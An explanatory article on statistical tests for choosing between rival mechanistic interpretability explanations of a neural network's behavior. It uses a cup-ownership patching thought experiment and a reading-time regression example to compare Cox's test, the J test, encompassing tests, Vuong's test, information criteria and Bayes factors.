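# Statistical tests for choosing between rival mechanistic explanations of a behavior

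## What it means for two mechanistic explanations to compete

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining and altering the computation inside it. Engineers design the network and the training process, but training sets the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up following. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as having learned an algorithm whose steps are carried out by different parts of it. Researchers try to work out what the steps are and which part carries out each one.

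Two groups may study the same network on the same task, propose different algorithms, and each find that theirs fits the data well. If one algorithm is a simpler version of the other, there is a standard statistical method for deciding whether the extra detail is worth keeping. That method does not directly apply when neither algorithm is a simplification of the other.

### The parts of a network

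Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. Activations change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed. The main list at each token, the residual stream, is a running total. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the total after any layer as the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can study each one separately.

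Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons do the adding. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a weight for every token it can read from and copies in a weighted mix of information from those tokens. In a left-to-right language model, a head can read only from the current token and earlier ones. Multi-layer perceptrons transform the numbers at each token separately.

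Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for meaning in directions or patterns across many neurons. They call such a pattern a feature when it represents one property of the input, for instance that a word names a color. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behavior associated with that property. They warn that a feature that meets this requirement may not be the only one. For example, a direction that steers a model toward refusing requests may be one of several structures that represent refusal.

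A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a behavior. The best-known small example continues repeated text: after the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. One attention head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a later head uses that information to attend to C and raises its probability.

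### Interventions and faithfulness

Activations can contain information that the network never uses, so researchers intervene as well as observe. Ablation replaces a component's activations with zeros, an average or some other reference value to remove its contribution. Activation patching replaces them with activations recorded on another input, and the researcher then checks how the output changes.

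Both operations yield scores for a circuit. Barez and colleagues define necessity as one minus the model's performance with the circuit ablated divided by the full model's performance. Sufficiency is the model's performance with everything outside the circuit replaced, divided by the full model's performance. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly, 18 with the circuit ablated, and 72 with everything outside the circuit replaced. Necessity is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8, and sufficiency is 72/90 = 0.8.

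Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior, including its mistakes. If the circuit and the model each get 90 of 100 prompts right but fail on different prompts, they have the same accuracy but disagree on 20 prompts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measure this disagreement with circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and model give different outputs, which is 0.2 in this example. Real circuits are seldom perfectly faithful. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behavior.

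A circuit only identifies where a computation happens, so even if it gets a perfect score, two people can agree on which heads matter and disagree about what those heads compute.

### An algorithm and a mapping

Méloux and colleagues divide a mechanistic explanation into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is an algorithm with named variables and steps. The "where" is a circuit and a mapping, which assigns each variable to a group of neurons and specifies which of their activations correspond to each of the variable's values. Every value must correspond to some activations.

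The mapping should also be consistent, meaning that two ways of computing the output of a step in the algorithm give the same answer. One way is to run the network forward from the activations that represent the step's inputs, then translate the result into the algorithm's variables. The other is to translate those activations first, then carry out the step.

Under this definition, two explanations conflict if they address the same behavior and simplify the network by the same strategy, but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second kind of conflict is easy to overlook. Two teams can agree on every step of the algorithm but disagree about where it is implemented, so they would expect different results from ablating a given head.

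Méloux and colleagues borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics for the case where no conflict between explanations remains. A statistical parameter is identifiable if the data, under the model's assumptions, determine it uniquely. Likewise, a question about a network's mechanism is identifiable if the permitted evidence leaves exactly one answer, apart from differences everyone agrees to ignore.

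### Who owns the blue cup?

Suppose a language model receives the text "Ann has the red cup, Bob has the blue cup. The blue cup belongs to" and continues with "Bob". Here are two hypotheses about how it does so.

Under the position hypothesis, the model identifies the clause that contains the blue cup, carries forward the cue "second clause", and retrieves the owner named there. Under the word hypothesis, it carries forward the cue "blue" and retrieves the owner linked to that word. Both algorithms start from the same question and produce the same name, so they differ only in the intermediate variable.

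Ordinary prompts cannot distinguish the two explanations, because as long as each color occurs in only one clause, the clause at the blue cup's position is also the one containing the word "blue". Reordering the sentence, changing the names and colors, or collecting more prompts of this kind does not help.

Patching can distinguish the position hypothesis from the word hypothesis. We run the model on a second prompt with the clauses swapped, "Bob has the blue cup, Ann has the red cup. The blue cup belongs to", and record the activations that carry the cue. On the position hypothesis they now encode "first clause", while on the word hypothesis they still encode "blue". We then copy them into the run on the original prompt, where Ann's clause comes first. The position hypothesis predicts that the model will answer "Ann", and the word hypothesis predicts "Bob".

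| Test | Position hypothesis | Word hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Bob | Bob |
| Prompt with clauses swapped | Bob | Bob |
| Original prompt, with the cue from the swapped prompt | Ann | Bob |

The patch in the last row is a discriminating intervention, one for which the rivals predict different outcomes. The answer "Ann" would be hard to explain under the word hypothesis, since neither prompt yields that answer by itself. "Bob" would be weaker evidence, because the model also answers "Bob" if the patch missed the activations that matter. The position algorithm could then be right and only the mapping wrong. The model might also carry a direct pointer to the name Bob, which is a third hypothesis.

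A better design adds a third owner, Cy with a green cup, to the original prompt and takes the cue from another prompt, which asks about a green cup mentioned in its first clause. Position then predicts Ann, word matching predicts Cy, and a patch with no effect leaves the answer as Bob. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) build their prompt pairs so that each candidate mechanism leads to a different answer, and none leads to the original one.

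The cups are a thought experiment, and the word hypothesis is too simple for a real left-to-right model. "Blue" comes after "Bob", so no information about the color can reach the position of the name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rule out direct word-based retrieval for this word order. Interventions of the same general kind have been done on trained models. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) reports one that altered position information without changing the words.

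### Nested, overlapping and strictly non-nested pairs

Statisticians classify pairs of models by how their possible predictions relate, and the same classification applies to mechanistic explanations. *Testing non-nested structural equation models* (Merkle, You and Preacher, 2014) defines two models as nested if every setting of one model's parameters has an equivalent setting in the other. Two models are non-nested if each can make predictions the other cannot. Non-nested models are overlapping if they make identical predictions in some populations and strictly non-nested if they never do.

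The cup hypotheses can illustrate all of these once they allow for error. The position hypothesis has an error rate *e*, so the model gives the owner in the indicated clause with probability 1 − *e* and the other owner with probability *e*. The word hypothesis has an error rate *d*, defined in the same way. Both rates can range from 0 to ½.

- **Nested.** The error-free position hypothesis is the noisy one with *e* fixed at 0. The noisy version can match anything the error-free version predicts.
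- **Overlapping.** On ordinary prompts the position and word hypotheses agree whenever *e* = *d*. On the patched prompt, position gives "Ann" with probability 1 − *e* and word matching gives it with probability *d*. Agreement on both kinds of trial therefore requires *e* = *d* = ½, where the model is flipping a coin between the names.
- **Strictly non-nested.** Cap both error rates at 0.1. On patched trials the position hypothesis now predicts "Ann" at least 90 percent of the time and the word hypothesis at most 10 percent. No setting makes them agree.

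Two non-nested hypotheses can also be special cases of a larger one. Suppose the model follows position on a share *w* of trials and the word on the rest. Setting *w* to 1 gives the position hypothesis, and setting it to 0 gives the word hypothesis. A network could mix the two, so evidence against one hypothesis does not necessarily prove the other.

Merkle and colleagues separate overlap, a relation between two models in general, from distinguishability, which concerns one particular population. Overlapping models may be distinguishable in one population but not in another. Schneider, Chalmers and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Selection of Nested and Non-Nested Item Response Models using Vuong Tests* that there is no basis for choosing between two models that are indistinguishable in the population of interest, even though one will usually fit any given sample a little better by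 chance.

For explanations of a network, the query distribution plays the role of the population. It is the set of inputs and interventions on which the explanations are judged, with the weight each receives. The cup hypotheses are indistinguishable at any sample size if this set contains only ordinary prompts, but they become distinguishable if one trial in a hundred is patched, even though most of the data is still irrelevant to the choice. The researcher who picks the queries therefore partly decides whether the explanations compete. The formal tests that go back to Vuong's *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989) take the source of the data as given.

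### When the choice stays open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the term contrastive underdetermination for cases where the evidence supports several theories at once. This problem arises even when every prediction succeeds. In holist underdetermination, a prediction fails and the experiment does not show which assumption is wrong. For example, if the answer after the first patch above is "Bob", either the algorithm or the mapping could be wrong.

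Sometimes rival explanations predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run yet. This is true of the cup hypotheses until someone patches the cue, and the remedy is to run that experiment. The philosopher Larry Sklar called such underdetermination transient. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, gives the example of the particle and wave theories of light, which offered competing accounts of refraction and other effects until the white spot experiment decided between them. However, such an experiment decides only between the theories being compared. Méloux and colleagues note that interpretability has no systematic method for choosing which candidate algorithms to test, so the right one may not be among them.

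The problem is worse if the rivals agree on every permitted test. This is permanent underdetermination, because more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. The standard example from physics is Newton's universe, which yields the same observations whether all of it is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

How permanent a tie is depends on what "permitted" covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin object that better instruments change what can be observed, so theories that are equivalent today may not stay equivalent. The cup model is a small example from interpretability. No prompt will break the tie, but someone with access to the model's activations can break it in an afternoon. Even access to activations isn't always enough, because Méloux and colleagues found very small networks in which conflicting explanations all passed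 the same causal tests perfectly.

Sometimes two explanations differ only in their labels and so do not disagree. For example, one researcher might number the clauses 1 and 2 and another 0 and 1, while both assign the same activations to the same clauses. Tulodziecki requires rival theories to be logically incompatible because otherwise they may just be variants of a single theory. Writing out each explanation's algorithm and mapping in full is a good way to check whether relabeling removes every difference, which would leave nothing to test.

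One response to a permanent tie is to treat it as this harmless kind and drop the claims that the evidence cannot settle. A Newtonian can drop any claim about the absolute velocity of the universe and lose very little. Doing the same in interpretability loses more, because the disputed claim may be the explanation itself. Without the claim about position or word matching, all that remains of the two cup hypotheses is that the model somehow finds the owner of the blue cup, which is already clear from the output.

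## Statistical tests for models neither of which contains the other

When two explanations predict different data, choosing between them is a statistical problem. Economists faced this problem early because their theories often explain the same figures with different variables. *Non-nested Hypothesis Testing* (Pesaran and Weeks, 2004) gives unemployment, inflation and output growth as examples. Most of the tests below come from econometrics, and they work only on models that assign a probability to every possible result. They can be used on the cup hypotheses once those have error rates, but not on a purely verbal account of a network.

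### Likelihood and distance from the truth

A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data. For independent observations, this is a product of many small numbers, so statisticians add their logarithms instead.

Suppose ten patched trials of the cup experiment produce seven answers of "Ann" and three of "Bob", and each hypothesis has a fixed error rate of 10 percent. The position hypothesis gives "Ann" a probability of 0.9, so its log-likelihood is 7 ln 0.9 + 3 ln 0.1 = −7.6. The word hypothesis gives "Ann" a probability of 0.1, so its log-likelihood is 7 ln 0.1 + 3 ln 0.9 = −16.4. The log-likelihood ratio is the difference, 8.8, which favors the position hypothesis.

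Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a model is from the process that really generates the data. If *p* is the true distribution and *f* the model's,

KL(*p*, *f*) = E[ln *p*(*y*) − ln *f*(*y*)],

where the average E is over data drawn from *p*. The divergence is zero if the model matches the truth exactly, and positive otherwise. Suppose the network really answers "Ann" 70 percent of the time. The divergence is then 0.15 for the position hypothesis and 1.03 for the word hypothesis.

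We don't know *p*, but ln *p*(*y*) appears in both divergences and cancels when we subtract one from the other. The average log-likelihood difference per trial, 8.8/10 = 0.88, therefore estimates how much closer the position hypothesis is to the truth. It does not measure how close either hypothesis is to the truth. Here both are wrong, since neither predicts 70 percent.

Most models also have parameters to estimate. As the sample grows, the maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the values that bring the model as close as possible to the truth. If the model is wrong, these can't be true values, so statisticians call them pseudo-true values.

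### Why the ordinary likelihood-ratio test fails

The standard test for nested models compares their maximized log-likelihoods. The larger model's is never lower, because it includes the smaller model as a special case. If the smaller model is true, any gain from the larger one comes from fitting noise. By Wilks's theorem, twice that gain follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. With one extra parameter, twice the gain exceeds 3.84 in only 5 percent of samples, so a value above 3.84 is evidence that the parameter belongs in the model.

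An invented example shows what goes wrong for a non-nested pair. A psychologist measures how long readers spend on each of 100 words. One model explains reading time by the word's length, the other by its rarity:

- Length model: time = *β* × length + noise
- Rarity model: time = *γ* × rarity + noise

The psychologist rescales all three variables to have mean 0 and variance 1, so each estimated slope equals a correlation. Long words tend to be rare, and the correlation between length and rarity is 0.5. Reading time has a correlation of 0.60 with length and 0.35 with rarity. The length model therefore leaves a residual variance of 1 − 0.60² = 0.64, and the rarity model leaves 1 − 0.35² = 0.8775. With normally distributed noise, the log-likelihood ratio is

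*L* = (*n*/2) ln(0.8775/0.64) = 50 × 0.316 = 15.8

in favor of length.

The chi-squared table can't be used to judge this number. The two models have equally many parameters, which would mean zero degrees of freedom, and the ratio could have come out negative. Also, when the smaller of two nested models is true, the gain stays small however much data there is. But if the length model is true here, *L* keeps growing in proportion to the number of words, because no choice of *γ* lets the rarity model reproduce the length model's predictions. So a ratio of 15.8 could even be too small for the length model to be true.

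### Cox's test

The statistician David Cox proposed a solution in 1961 and 1962. Instead of comparing *L* with zero, compare it with the value it should have if one of the models is true. For models *F* and *G*, with *L* the log-likelihood ratio of *F* over *G*, the statistic for testing *F* is

*T* = *L* − E*_F_*[*L*],

where E*_F_* is the expected value under *F*, with *F*'s parameters at their estimates.

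To test the length model, suppose that it is true and its slope is 0.60. Because rare words tend to be long, a regression of reading time on rarity alone would still give a slope of 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is the pseudo-true value of *γ* under the length model. That slope explains 9 percent of the variance and leaves 0.91 unexplained, so the expected ratio is 50 ln(0.91/0.64) = 17.6. The observed ratio is 15.8, which gives *T* = −1.8.

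We then need to know how much *T* varies by chance. Wilson (2007), in *A Hybrid Test for Non-Nested Models*, gives Cox's variance for a model with one parameter as

*n* × [Var(*d*) − Cov(*d*, *s*)² / Var(*s*)],

where *d* is the log-likelihood difference for one observation and *s*, the score, is the derivative of *F*'s log-likelihood with respect to its parameter. The variances and the covariance are all those expected under *F*. The second term is there because the same data also determine *F*'s estimate. Part of the chance variation in *L* shifts the expected ratio as well, and cancels.

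Regressions have a simpler formula, which *Several Tests for Model Specification in the Presence of Alternative Hypotheses* (Davidson and MacKinnon, 1980) restates from earlier work. The formula gives a standard error of 2.3 here, so *T* is 0.8 standard errors below zero and the test does not reject the length model.

The reverse test assumes that the rarity model is true, with a slope of 0.35. A regression on length would then give a slope of 0.175, and the rarity model should fit better than the length model by 5.0. It fits worse by 15.8. The test statistic is the observed difference minus the expected one, or −20.8. With a standard error of 1.5, that is about −14 standard errors, so the test rejects the rarity model.

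A model can also fail if it beats its rival by more than it predicts. If reading time had no correlation with rarity, *L* would rise to 22.3, favoring length more strongly. But the length model predicts a correlation of 0.30 and an *L* of only 17.6. The statistic would be about 2.1 standard errors above zero, which is evidence against the length model. Wilson therefore counts an unusually large p-value against a model, as well as an unusually small one.

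Each model can pass or fail, so there are four possible outcomes. If only one passes, it is the natural choice, although it has been tested against only one rival.

If the test rejects both models, the true model is probably neither of them. Wilson simulated this case by drawing 1,000 samples of 50 observations from a source that produced equal numbers of zeros and ones. The candidates were the Poisson and geometric distributions, two standard models for counts. Both are wrong here because they predict that about one count in ten will be 2 or more. Cox's test rejected both in 996 samples. When the data were geometric, with a mean of 0.8, the test picked the geometric model in 764 samples, kept both models in 158 and wrongly rejected the geometric model in 78.

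If the test rejects neither model, the data are too weak to separate them. In *Model-family selection and recovery-gate design in generator-based noise tomography*, Huang (2026) calculates how weak the data can be for two non-nested families of noise model in quantum processors. Huang uses a goodness-of-fit test, which also judges each family separately and can reject both. At the reference setting, the wrong family misses the device's signal by only 0.4 to 0.6 percent. With the usual 100,000 measurements per quantity, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate detects the wrong family about 5 percent of the time, which is no better than chance, and Huang classes the result as "undecided". Detecting the wrong family 80 percent of the time would take 11 million measurements for one type of device and 6.7 million for the other. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between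 the wrong family's prediction and the signal, so halving the gap quadruples the number of measurements.

Cox's test can reject true models too often in small samples. *Power and finite sample properties*, from the handbook *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics*, reports that simulation studies of regression models repeatedly found this problem, and that adjusting the statistic's mean and variance reduced it substantially. The test can also be slow when no formula gives the expected ratio, because the analyst must then simulate many datasets and refit both models to each one. Wilson needed 143 minutes for one comparison on 240 observations and abandoned another that would have taken nine days.

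### Artificial nesting and the J test

Another approach is to build a larger model that contains both rivals, and then use ordinary tests on that. For the reading example, the combined model is

time = (1 − *α*) × *β* × length + *α* × *γ* × rarity + noise.

Setting *α* = 0 gives the length model and *α* = 1 gives the rarity model. The data cannot determine *α*, because a coefficient of 0.1 on rarity might mean *α* = 0.2 and *γ* = 0.5, or *α* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.2.

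Davidson and MacKinnon get around this by estimating the rival model first. To test the length model, fit the rarity model by itself, take its fitted values (0.35 × rarity) and add them to the length regression as one extra variable:

time = *b* × length + *α* × (0.35 × rarity) + noise.

The J test is the ordinary t-test of whether *α* is zero. It is named for estimating *α* jointly with the tested model's coefficients. If the length model is true, the rarity model's fitted values add nothing once length is in the regression, and the t-statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples. If the rarity model is true, the estimate of *α* approaches 1 as the sample grows.

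In the example, the estimate of *α* is 0.19 and the t-statistic is 0.7, so the test does not reject the length model. This regression does not test the rarity model, even though 0.19 is far from 1. Davidson and MacKinnon warn that the t-statistic is valid only if the length model is true. To test the rarity model, one has to add the length model's fitted values to the rarity regression. The estimate of *α* is then 0.94 and the t-statistic is 6.1, so the test rejects the rarity model.

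Cox's test and the J test agree here, but the Cox statistic for the rarity model is −14, more than twice the size of the J statistic. Davidson and MacKinnon saw the same pattern in real data. They worry that analysts who get used to very large Cox statistics will dismiss values between 2.5 and 3.5, which are strong evidence against a model.

Davidson and MacKinnon compared five deliberately simple models of US consumer spending, using 82 quarters of data from 1954 to 1974. All five related spending to income, but they differed in whether they also included wealth, past income or the previous quarter's spending, and in what form. Davidson and MacKinnon tested every model against every other, with 2.5 as the threshold. The tests rejected one model in seven of the ten pairs and both models in the other three.

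The model that multiplied powers of income and the previous quarter's spending had the highest log-likelihood. It also passed when tested against three of its four rivals, each of which failed when tested against it. The J test extends easily to several rivals by adding all their fitted values to the tested model at once. All five models failed this joint test. This one did best, but its statistic was 18.8, and a true model's statistic would exceed 14.9 in only one of 200 samples.

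Davidson and MacKinnon conclude that their procedure is for testing whether a model is correctly specified. They recommend an information criterion instead for someone who only has to pick one of the candidates.

### Encompassing

The pseudo-true slope of 0.30 was a step in computing Cox's statistic, but it can also serve as a test by itself. If the length model is right, it should be able to account for the slope obtained by regressing reading time on rarity. Econometricians say that one model encompasses another if it can account for the other's results in this way.

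The test compares the rival's actual estimate with the value predicted for it:

contrast = *γ̂* − *γ*(*β̂*),

where *γ̂* is the estimated rarity slope and *γ*(*β̂*) is its pseudo-true value under the fitted length model. Here the contrast is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, with a standard error of 0.07. The length model accounts for the rarity model's result. In the other direction, the rarity model predicts a length slope of 0.175 and the actual slope is 0.60. That contrast, 0.425, is 6.1 standard errors from zero, so the rarity model does not encompass the length model.

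These are the same t-statistics as in the J test, because each model has only one variable that the other lacks. The ordinary F test, which checks whether adding all of a rival's variables improves a model, gives the same answer in this case.

With more variables, the tests differ. *The Encompassing Principle and its Application to Testing Non-Nested Hypotheses* (Mizon and Richard, 1986) shows that all of them are encompassing tests of some kind. For two linear regressions, Mizon and Richard call the F test a "complete" parametric encompassing test because it checks everything the rival model estimates. The J test has one degree of freedom and checks a single combination of those estimates.

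A model can pass the J test even if it fails to explain its rival's results. Mizon and Richard describe this by distinguishing the hypothesis the analyst wants to test from the implicit null hypothesis, the broader set of situations in which the test will not reject the model even with unlimited data.

This can happen, for example, when a model with two predictors, A and B, replaces the rarity model. A and B are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with length. Reading time still has a correlation of 0.60 with length, and its correlations with A and B are 0.36 and 0.12.

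| Predictor | Slope the length model predicts | Actual slope | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.18 |

The length model is wrong about both slopes. In the J test, though, the extra variable is 0.36 × A + 0.12 × B, so what matters is the sum of the contrasts with those weights: 0.36 × 0.06 − 0.12 × 0.18 = 0. The estimate of *α* is exactly zero. If these correlations hold in the whole population, a larger sample will not help. The F test rejects the length model at the 5 percent level with just 100 words, and its statistic grows with the sample. (These correlations arise if reading time is really 0.72 × length − 0.24 × B plus noise, so neither candidate is true.)

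The F test's wider coverage can reduce its power. *Power and finite sample properties* cites an analysis in which the F test was less powerful than Cox-type tests whenever the rival had more than one variable of its own. That analysis assumed the rival was true, which favors a test concentrated on the rival's own predictions. Someone who suspects that both models may be wrong has more reason to use the F test.

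### Vuong's test

All the tests so far take one model as the null hypothesis and check whether the data contradict it. Fan and Liu (2016), in *Evaluating the relative merits of competing models*, object that Cox's test assumes one of the candidates is true, and that often neither is. With enough data, these tests will reject any simplified model. An analyst may already accept that both models are wrong and just want to know which is closer to the truth.

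That is the question behind the test in Quang Vuong's *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses*. Its null hypothesis is that the two models, each at its pseudo-true values, have the same Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. To carry it out, compute the log-likelihood difference for each observation,

*d_i* = ln *f*(*y_i*) − ln *g*(*y_i*),

using both models' fitted parameters. Then

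*z* = √*n* × mean(*d*) / sd(*d*).

This is essentially a paired t-test on the two models' scores. If the models are equally close and make different predictions, *z* is approximately standard normal in large samples. A value above 1.96 favors *F*, a value below −1.96 favors *G*, and any value in between is inconclusive.

In the reading example, the mean difference is 15.8/100 = 0.158. If the variables are jointly normal, the standard deviation of the differences is about 0.56. Then *z* = 10 × 0.158/0.56 = 2.8, so the length model is significantly closer to the truth.

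If reading time instead has a correlation of 0.60 with rarity, as it does with length, the two models fit equally well and Vuong's *z* is exactly 0. But the length model still predicts a rarity slope of 0.30, when the actual slope is 0.60, and the rarity model is wrong about length by the same amount. Cox's test and the J test firmly reject both models. Vuong's test does not detect that reading time in this sample depends on both length and rarity, with a coefficient of 0.4 on each.

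A significant result has the same limitation. When Wilson also ran Vuong's test on the 1,000 samples of zeros and ones, it chose the Poisson model every time, although Cox's test nearly always rejected both candidates on the same samples. The Poisson model is indeed closer to the truth than the geometric one, but it is still a bad description of data that never go above 1.

*J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models* (Tojeiro, Cribari-Neto and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two kinds of test are related. It compares probability distributions for patients' survival times, where there may be no regression to which fitted values could be added. Its version of the J test uses the log-likelihood differences instead, and before any correction the statistic is the square of Vuong's *z*. But unlike Vuong's test, its null hypothesis is that one particular model is true. If that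 model is true, the other must be further from the truth, so the average difference should not be zero. Tojeiro and colleagues therefore apply Cox's idea of centering to Vuong's statistic, by simulating data from the model they are testing to find the expected difference and then correcting for it.

The MJ test combines the tests of the individual models to check whether at least one candidate is correct. If it rejects that hypothesis, the analyst should look for a better model before choosing among the candidates.

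### When the models nearly coincide

Vuong's *z* is a ratio, and it is unreliable when both its parts are close to zero. This happens when two overlapping models make identical predictions at their pseudo-true values. Every *d_i* would be zero if we knew those values, but we have to estimate them, so the *d_i* differ slightly from zero because of estimation error alone. The ratio of their mean to their standard deviation then does not follow a normal distribution, even in very large samples.

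*A Nondegenerate Vuong Test* (Shi, 2014) reports a simulation that compares a regression with 15 predictors to a regression with one, using 1,000 observations. The two models are always equally close to the truth. When the predictors contributed nothing, a test that should have rejected the hypothesis of equal closeness 5 percent of the time rejected it 32 percent of the time.

A rough calculation shows why. Each useless coefficient fits noise, which raises the log-likelihood by about ½ on average, so the larger model gains about 7.5 and the smaller one 0.5, a difference of 7. Vuong's formula gives a standard error of about √16 = 4 for the total difference. So *z* tends to be near 7/4 = 1.75 in favor of the larger model, when it should be centered on zero.

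For overlapping models, Vuong proposed first testing whether the variance of the *d_i* is zero, which amounts to testing whether the models are distinguishable in the population being studied. The analyst compares *n* times the estimated variance with the distribution of a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, and computes *z* only if the variance is significantly above zero.

The preliminary test is not enough of a safeguard, because the problem also occurs when the models differ slightly. Shi repeated the simulation with each set of predictors explaining about 1.5 percent of the variance. The preliminary test usually detected that the models were now different, but *z* was still far from normal. The false rejection rate was 15 percent with or without the preliminary test. Models that do not overlap can have the same problem if their predictions are close enough.

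Shi's replacement removes the expected advantage from fitting noise, enlarges the variance estimate to keep the denominator from getting too close to zero, and takes its critical value from a simulation instead of the normal table. With these changes, the same procedure works whether or not the models overlap. Susanne Schennach and Daniel Wilhelm proposed an alternative that splits the sample and keeps the normal critical value. It is easier to run, but Shi finds it less powerful.

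Fan and Liu showed how much the correction matters in simulations that compared a model with one predictor against a model with 19, using 250 observations.

| True situation | Result | Vuong, one step | Vuong, with preliminary test | Shi's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models equally close | Wrongly prefers the larger model | 28% | 18% | 1% |
| Smaller model closer | Correctly prefers the smaller model | 2% | 2% | 32% |
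| Larger model closer | Correctly prefers the larger model | 99% | 34% | 30% |

Vuong's one-step test looks very powerful in the last row, but only because it favors the larger model regardless of which model is closer to the truth. Shi's test finds the closer model about equally often whether that model is the larger or the smaller one. Fan and Liu's own test, which has a similar correction and needs no simulated critical values, gives comparable results.

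The choice can still matter in a near-tie of this kind. Shi points out that models too close for the ordinary test can give quite different counterfactual predictions, that is, predictions about what would happen if something in the system were changed. The cup hypotheses, for example, predict different results when someone patches the cue.

### Information criteria, Bayes factors and held-out prediction

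Researchers often skip hypothesis tests and rank the models by a score. The two most common scores start from the maximized log-likelihood ℓ and add a penalty for the number of parameters *k*:

- Akaike information criterion: AIC = −2ℓ + 2*k*
- Bayesian information criterion: BIC = −2ℓ + *k* ln *n*

AIC and BIC can both compare models that aren't nested, and a lower score is better on each. AIC estimates how well each model would predict new data from the same source, up to a constant shared by all the candidates. BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison and penalizes parameters more heavily than AIC does once there are at least eight observations. But as Tojeiro and colleagues emphasize, some candidate always has the lowest score, even if all of them describe the data badly.

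BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison called the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two models' average likelihoods. Each average covers all of the model's parameter values, weighted by how plausible each value seemed before the data came in. Multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds gives the odds that one model is true compared with the other. Unlike a significance test, the Bayes factor can support a model as well as count against it.

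These averages depend on the prior weights even when there is plenty of data. If a researcher spreads a parameter's prior evenly over a range ten times as wide, and the data rule out the added part, the model's average likelihood falls about tenfold. The Bayes factor also changes about tenfold, even though the parameter estimates barely change.

The table gives the results for the reading example, first with the original correlation between reading time and rarity and then with the higher one. For methods that test each model separately, it gives both statistics in standard errors.

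| Method | Question | Correlation 0.35 | Correlation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | If this model is true, is the log-likelihood ratio about what we'd expect? | Length −0.8, rarity −14.2 | Both −7.7 |
| J | Do the rival's fitted values improve this model? | Length 0.7, rarity 6.1 | Both 4.7 |
| Encompassing | Does this model predict the rival's estimate? | Length 0.7, rarity 6.1 | Both 4.7 |
| Vuong | Is one model closer to the truth? | 2.8, for length | 0 |
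| AIC | Which model should predict new data better? | Length, by 31.6 | Tie |
| Bayes factor, from BIC | Which model made the data more probable? | 7 million to 1 for length | 1 to 1 |

In the first sample, Vuong's test and the Bayes factor both favor length, but a Bayes factor of 7 million to 1 seems far more decisive than a *z* of 2.8. Both come from the same log-likelihood ratio of 15.8. Vuong's test divides that ratio by its standard error of 5.6, which estimates how much the ratio would vary from one sample of words to another. A shift of one standard error would multiply or divide the Bayes factor by about 260. The Bayes factor correctly describes how strongly these data favor one model over the other, but it is misleading if we treat the two models as the only possibilities and conclude that the length model is almost certainly true.

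In the second sample, the Bayes factor leaves the odds unchanged. With equal prior odds, each model therefore ends up with a probability of one half, although the J test shows that both are wrong. The Bayesian remedy is to add the combined length-and-rarity model to the comparison, but this is possible only if someone has thought of that model.

A more direct way to measure predictive success is to fit each model on part of the data and score it on the rest. The average log-likelihood on held-out data penalizes overfitting, because fitting noise in the first part does not improve the score on the second. The score differences still vary by chance, so they also need a statistical test. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) reviews two ways to test whether models forecast equally well. One, following Kenneth West, compares the models at their pseudo-true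 parameter values. The other, following Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White, compares the models as estimated, with the estimation error included.

The model that forecasts better can be the false one. Suppose an outcome depends on a predictor with a slope of only 0.05, and the predictor and the noise both have variance 1. Leaving the predictor out adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the average squared error of a forecast. Including it means estimating the slope, which adds about 1/*n*. With 100 observations that is 0.01, so the model without the predictor forecasts better. The true model forecasts equally well only at about 400 observations. As an explanation of what produces the outcome, the smaller model is wrong at any sample size.

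## Applying the statistical tests to neural networks

Cox's test, the J test and Vuong's test need data that vary by chance and models that give every possible result a probability. A neural network computes the same output probabilities every time it runs on the same prompt, and a mechanistic explanation usually predicts one answer without giving its probability. To use the tests, a researcher has to add a source of chance variation to the data and turn each explanation into a model that gives every possible result a probability.

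No published study appears to have used any of the three tests to compare rival circuits or algorithms in a neural network. Researchers in other fields use them to compare mechanisms. *Model Selection for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023), for example, builds on Vuong's test to rank systems of equations that offer different causal explanations of the same data. The procedure below for the cup hypotheses is therefore a proposal, although interpretability researchers already use most of its parts.

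### Where the randomness comes from

The network is fixed, but the researcher draws the prompts from a larger set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a causal system in which only the input is random. The input determines everything downstream, including the effect of a patch. Patching requires a second draw, for the prompt that supplies the replacement activations.

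If the position hypothesis is wrong on one prompt in ten, it will be wrong on the same prompts every time they are run, so only new prompts add information. The blog post *Interpretability As A Science* points out that the set of prompts is sometimes small enough to run in full. There is then no sampling error, and the researcher can compute which hypothesis does better without a test.

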